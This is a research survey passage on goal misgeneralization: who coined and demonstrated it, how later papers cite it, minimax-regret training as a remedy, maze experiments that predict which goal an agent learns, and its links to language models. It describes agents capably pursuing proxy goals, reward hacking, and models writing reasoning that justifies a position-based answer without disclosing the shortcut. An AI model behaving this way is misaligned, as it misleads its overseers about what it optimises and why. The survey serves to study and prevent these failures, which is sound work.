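Shah and colleagues argued in 2022 that goal misgeneralization is a "strict subset" of generalization failures, and a more harmful one. The AI Safety Camp team had made the same argument in 2021. The best evidence in the 2022 paper comes from two tests of an agent that follows a guide. When the image was turned upside down, the agent got stuck near the top of the map. When the guide was misleading, the agent's score was strongly negative, whereas an agent that does nothing useful typically scores 0 or 1 in that world.

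This argument is much stronger for agents than for classifiers, since a classifier that gets better at detecting snow only mislabels the same photographs more reliably. Including classifiers in the category therefore weakens the reason for having it.

Anyone arguing that the forum writers renamed a known problem can draw most easily on Geirhos and colleagues. In April 2020, before either paper on goal misgeneralization appeared, they wrote that even shortcut learning "is not a novel phenomenon". They listed several older names for it, including dataset bias and the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioners' body language. They advised researchers not to credit a network with a high-level ability if a shortcut would explain its behavior. A skeptic could apply the same advice to goals and say that the CoinRun agent has merely learned to move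 right, which is how the camp team itself came to describe it.

Giving one problem many names can cause practical difficulties, and *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (November 2026) makes this complaint about causal confusion. Earlier researchers had described it under other names, such as the "inertia problem", in which a driving system that can see its own speed learns that a stopped car stays stopped. Researchers developed a separate fix for each version, and nobody has shown that any of these fixes works for another version.

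The charge of renaming a known problem is fair about the cause, because academic researchers had already shown that several solutions can fit the same correct data and that training may settle on a proxy. The charge is less fair about the distinction between losing a skill and misusing it, which the forum writers stated more clearly and connected to the danger from capable agents.

The two teams cited much of this older work. The 2021 preprint cites both papers on inverse reinforcement learning, and the ICML paper adds shortcut learning, underspecification and the 2010 article on evolution. The DeepMind paper cites the work on underspecification and the wolf classifier. But neither the preprint nor the DeepMind paper cites de Haan and colleagues, who had published their experiments on misled imitators four months before Evan Hubinger asked on the forum for someone to run such experiments.

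## Whom later research credits

By 2025, researchers who mentioned goal misgeneralization usually cited the two 2022 papers together and gave much less attention to the forum posts behind them.

### Ten works from 2025 and 2026

Ten works published between February 2025 and September 2026 give a rough picture of whom later research credits. Each discusses goal misgeneralization and cites at least one of the 2022 papers, but they otherwise differ a lot. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reviews the science of AI risk for governments, and *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) sets out Google DeepMind's safety plans. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* and *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) report new experiments with agents in mazes. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization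 in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) is about agents that plan by proposing targets.

*Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) and *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) concern language models. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) and *The Veto Variable* (2026) make broader arguments about AI risk.

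| Date | Work | Whom it cites | What for |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* | Shah and colleagues | Goal misgeneralization |
| April 2025 | *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* | Both 2022 papers | Goal misgeneralization |
| July 2025 | *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* | Both 2022 papers | Examples and name |
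| | | Paul Christiano | Distinction between two kinds of failure |
| | | Evan Hubinger, Matthew Barnett | Ideas for experiments |
| November 2025 | *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* | Langosco and colleagues | Distinction between two kinds of failure |
| February 2026 | *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Both 2022 papers | Goal misgeneralization |
| May 2026 | Brown and Young | Both 2022 papers | Definition |
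| June 2026 | *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* | Both 2022 papers | Definition |
| June 2026 | *Reframing AI Loss of Control* | Both 2022 papers | One of several names for misaligned goals |
| August 2026 | *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* | Langosco and colleagues | Introducing the idea in deep reinforcement learning |
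| September 2026 | *The Veto Variable* | Both 2022 papers | Demonstrations |

At least seven of the ten cite both papers. Most credit the two equally, although *The Veto Variable* says that the camp team "demonstrated" the failure and that Shah and colleagues supplied "companion demonstrations". The experiments appeared in that order.

A sample of ten works can show that a citation habit exists, but not how common it is. Since all ten use the term, they also can't show how many researchers describe the same failure in other words or cite nobody for it.

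### Credit for the distinction and the experiments

The ten works disagree most about who first separated failures of skill from failures of goal. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* credits the camp team, which it says "proposed a dichotomy of two dimensions". Vladimir Mikulik had described the same two dimensions in a 2019 post with a similar title. The camp team acknowledged his post, but a later summary of the team's paper omitted the acknowledgement.

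*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* cites an older source, a blog post that Christiano published in February 2018. Christiano separated "benign" failures, in which an agent stops behaving capably in a new situation, from "malign" ones, in which it capably pursues an unintended objective. Citing this post, which Mikulik had also drawn on, is reasonable, but the reference list includes neither Mikulik's own post nor the 2019 paper on learned optimization.

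The same paper gives by far the fullest credit for the experiments. An appendix note on the origin of each test environment says that Barnett "originated the idea" of moving an agent from a maze where keys are scarce to one where they are not. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann had left him out when they described his game in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*.

The appendix also credits Hubinger with the idea of a navigation task that uses "a location proxy". This is nearly right, but the proxy in Hubinger's proposal was the green arrow, not a location.

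The 2025 paper therefore still cites posts by two of the three forum authors, though only at the back. The people who wrote it were unusually well placed to know the history. They include David Krueger, who had joined the camp team for the ICML version, and they thank Lauro Langosco and Rohin Shah for their help.

Later research can also cite the 2022 papers for something different from what they described. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* cites both for "goal misgeneralisation or misspecification" and lists this beside outer misalignment, reward hacking and several other names. It says they all describe a similar underlying mechanism but may differ technically. The difference may not matter much to an argument about people losing control, but it matters a great deal to anyone trying to fix a system, because a better reward would not have helped the agent that ran past the coin.

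### Citation counts and the two terms

*LN*, a set of reading notes on *Risks from Learned Optimization*, lists "500+" citations for that paper but gives neither a database nor a date. The figure is consistent with the paper being well known, but ranking it against the two 2022 papers by citations would require counts for all three from the same database on the same day.

The camp team's work, by Langosco and colleagues, is particularly easy to miscount because it goes by several names. Jacob Steinhardt calls it "Koch et al.", ICML's proceedings list its first author as "Lauro Langosco Di Langosco", and the online catalog ML Anthology suggests citing it as "Di Langosco et al." Brown and Young date it to 2023, most other researchers to 2022, and the preprint's catalog entry to 2021.

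A database that fails to merge these entries will undercount citations of the camp team's paper. The DeepMind paper has kept one title and one first author, so the database would overstate its relative influence.

"Goal misgeneralization" is the standard term across the ten works, in machine learning preprints as well as in the international report. The ten works can't show whether it is now more common than "inner alignment", because a paper that used only the older term would not be among them. The older vocabulary is still in use. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* describes a badly chosen training objective as an "outer alignment" failure, citing Hubinger and his co-authors, but it calls the other half of the problem goal misgeneralization.

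This mixture makes some sense, because "inner alignment" is closely tied to mesa-optimizers. Experimental papers have probably come to prefer the newer term, "goal misgeneralization", but that is a guess about how researchers choose terms, and writers on the Alignment Forum may well choose differently.

### Training against the worst case

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* is the most developed attempt to prevent the failure. It starts with the observation that an agent may learn a proxy because the training levels that would expose the mistake are too rare to affect its average score.

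The paper calls a level "distinguishing" if an agent could pursue the proxy perfectly there and still fall short on the true goal by more than some amount C. In a maze where the agent should find the cheese, the level is usually distinguishing if the cheese is away from its usual corner. Let α be the share of distinguishing levels in training and β their share in deployment. Suppose also that scores run from 0 to 1, and that training finds a policy within ε of the best possible average score. The first theorem is that if

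α ≤ ε

then some policy meets that standard in training, pursues the proxy perfectly in deployment, and falls short there by more than βC.

The proof is that a policy that pursues the proxy perfectly also gets the best possible true score on ordinary levels and loses at most 1 point on each distinguishing level, so its average loss in training is at most α. If 1 percent of the training mazes are distinguishing, an agent that always runs to the corner loses at most 0.01 on average, and training that stops within 0.01 of the optimum may never correct it. If every maze in deployment is distinguishing and C is 0.9, the same agent loses more than 0.9.

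The theorem shows only that such a policy can pass. Whether training will find one depends on the network's inductive biases, which the paper deliberately leaves out.

The proposed remedy is to train against regret, which is the difference between the best possible score on a level and the score the agent gets:

G(π; θ) = max over π′ of V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ)

Here θ is a level, π is the agent's policy and V is its expected score. An adversary looks for the mix of levels with the highest regret, and the agent trains to minimize that regret. An agent that ignores the cheese will therefore keep meeting mazes with the cheese somewhere else. The second theorem is that any policy within ε of the best worst-case regret is also within ε of the best possible score in deployment, whatever mix of those levels it meets. This is because, if the agent can see the whole level, some policy has zero regret on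 every level, so a policy with close to the lowest worst-case regret must be close to optimal on all of them.

It matters that the adversary looks for regret rather than just low scores. If it looked only for low scores, it could choose mazes where walls block off the cheese. Even a perfect agent gets nothing in those mazes, so regret is zero and there is nothing to learn.

The guarantee holds only if someone can train the agent on distinguishing levels and the reward is still correct on them. It is weaker if the agent can't observe everything about the level. The first condition is the hardest to meet outside a game, since a designer who could generate every situation the system will face would already have much less of a problem.

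### How well it worked

The researchers built three small games on 13-by-13 grids, two based on the camp team's mazes and one on keys and chests. The cheese is usually in the top left corner in the first game and on a dish in the second. In the third, training levels normally have 3 keys and 10 chests, while test levels have 10 keys and 3 chests.

They compared ordinary training, which draws levels from a fixed mix, with two methods that favor high-regret levels. One stores these levels and replays them. The other, ACCEL, also edits them to make new ones. They varied the share of distinguishing levels from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, and also ran comparisons with none and with only such levels.

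With ordinary training, agents pursued the wrong goal in the corner and keys games until distinguishing levels made up about 10 percent of the total. In the dish game, 1 percent was enough to prevent this. All the regret-based methods produced agents that found the cheese in the corner game at 1 percent, and some of the methods did so at lower percentages.

The best results came from ACCEL with an "oracle" that calculates the exact highest possible score on each level. This combination resisted goal misgeneralization at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels tested, even 1 in 100,000. ACCEL could also prevent the failure when the original mix had no distinguishing levels, if its edits could create them.

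However, the oracle isn't available for most real tasks. For keys and chests, it had to compare 21,600 possible orders of collecting things on a tiny grid. The more practical method assumes that the highest score the agent has ever achieved on a level is the highest possible. In the keys game, this estimate made ACCEL do worse than ordinary training. When chests are scarce, agents rarely get a high score by chance, so the method tends to underestimate how much better they could have done.

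The exact percentages also depend on how the researchers built the games. In the dish game, they included the dish's position six times in the agent's input to encourage the agent to rely on the dish. According to the paper, moving the coin in 2 percent of CoinRun levels "prevents" the failure, but in the camp team's 2021 results it only made the failure rarer.

The same paper lists different remedies that other researchers have tried. Starace (2023) gave agents descriptions of their task in ordinary language, and Trinh and colleagues (2024) studied agents that can ask an expert, at a penalty, when a situation looks unfamiliar. Asking an expert may be useful when nobody can produce distinguishing levels before deployment.

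### Predicting which goal an agent learns

Even if designers can't prevent the failure, they might be able to predict it. An early attempt at prediction by Dorn et al., in *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning*, was not encouraging. Their agents generally pursued a mixture of the possible goals, and the choice between them was often "inexplicable".

Brown and Young found much more order. They trained agents in 8-by-8 mazes to reach an object with a particular color and shape, such as a red cross. Some agents had one goal throughout, while others trained on one goal for 3 million steps and then on another for 3 million more. The main analysis covers 108 agents, 12 with one stage of training and 96 with two. The researchers then put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first, running 100 episodes for each of the 276 pairs of 24 objects.

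Nothing in training required the agents to choose consistently between objects. To test whether they did, Brown and Young gave each object a score s for each agent and modeled the chance that the agent picks object A over object B as

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s_A − s_B)))

If A beats B 73 percent of the time and B beats C 73 percent of the time, this model implies that A beats C about 88 percent of the time. An agent with inconsistent preferences would not fit this pattern. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the more popular object in 89.7 percent of the rest. This supports describing such agents as having "goals", since one short list of scores predicts their choices in mazes not used to fit the scores.

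The agents mostly generalized by shape rather than color, whereas the camp team's agent had done the opposite. The two teams used different objects and images, so neither result is wrong, but the camp team's result can't be a general rule about which feature networks generalize by.

After the second stage of training, agents also continued to favor features of the first goal, even those that had no part in the second. If the two goals shared a feature, the agents came to value it more and learned less about the new features. Swapping the two stages could therefore change an agent's final preferences considerably.

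Brown and Young turned these patterns into a forecasting method that they call latent policy gradients. Instead of simulating the whole network, it tracks a few numbers that determine the agent's preferences and adjusts them in the direction that would earn more reward at each stage of training. For a single goal with no other object in the maze, the quantity it increases is

J = p + τh(p)

where p is the predicted chance of reaching the goal, h(p) measures how uncertain that outcome is, and τ sets how far the model should expect the agent to fall short of perfection. They report that it predicts well, including for kinds of training sequence it was not fitted to.

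Brown and Young's maze results complement the theorems on regret, which show when a wrong goal can survive training but not which one will. The results also suggest that a designer who examines only the last stage of training may miss the source of the problem. Brown and Young had language models in mind because companies train them in several stages, but experiments in small mazes can't show that the same patterns hold in language models.

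### Language models

*Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* reports a more direct test with language models. The training set consists of multiple-choice questions whose correct answer is always A. All the labels are correct, but the model learns to choose answers by position rather than content, and its behavior also changes on kinds of data it never trained on. The paper compares this to CoinRun, with position A corresponding to the end of the level.

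The comparison works well for the feedback, which is correct in both cases, but less well for competence. Running to the end of a level takes skill and choosing A takes none, so the behavior alone resembles the classifier that sorted stars and moons by their location. A researcher would need other evidence that the model has kept its abilities, such as a capable chain of reasoning that argues for the wrong answer. The paper cites a 2023 study that found something like this. Models shown examples in which the answer was always A produced reasoning to justify A without mentioning the pattern, and their accuracy fell by up to 36 percent.

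Researchers who fine-tune language models now also cite the 2022 papers as background to emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow subject makes it misbehave much more broadly. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* puts both under the heading "Unintended Misgeneralization". In both goal misgeneralization and emergent misalignment, a model carries something from training into situations where nobody wanted it. But some of the training sets that produce emergent misalignment consist of harmful advice or examples of reward hacking, so the feedback rewards bad behavior from the start. Goal misgeneralization by definition excludes such cases.
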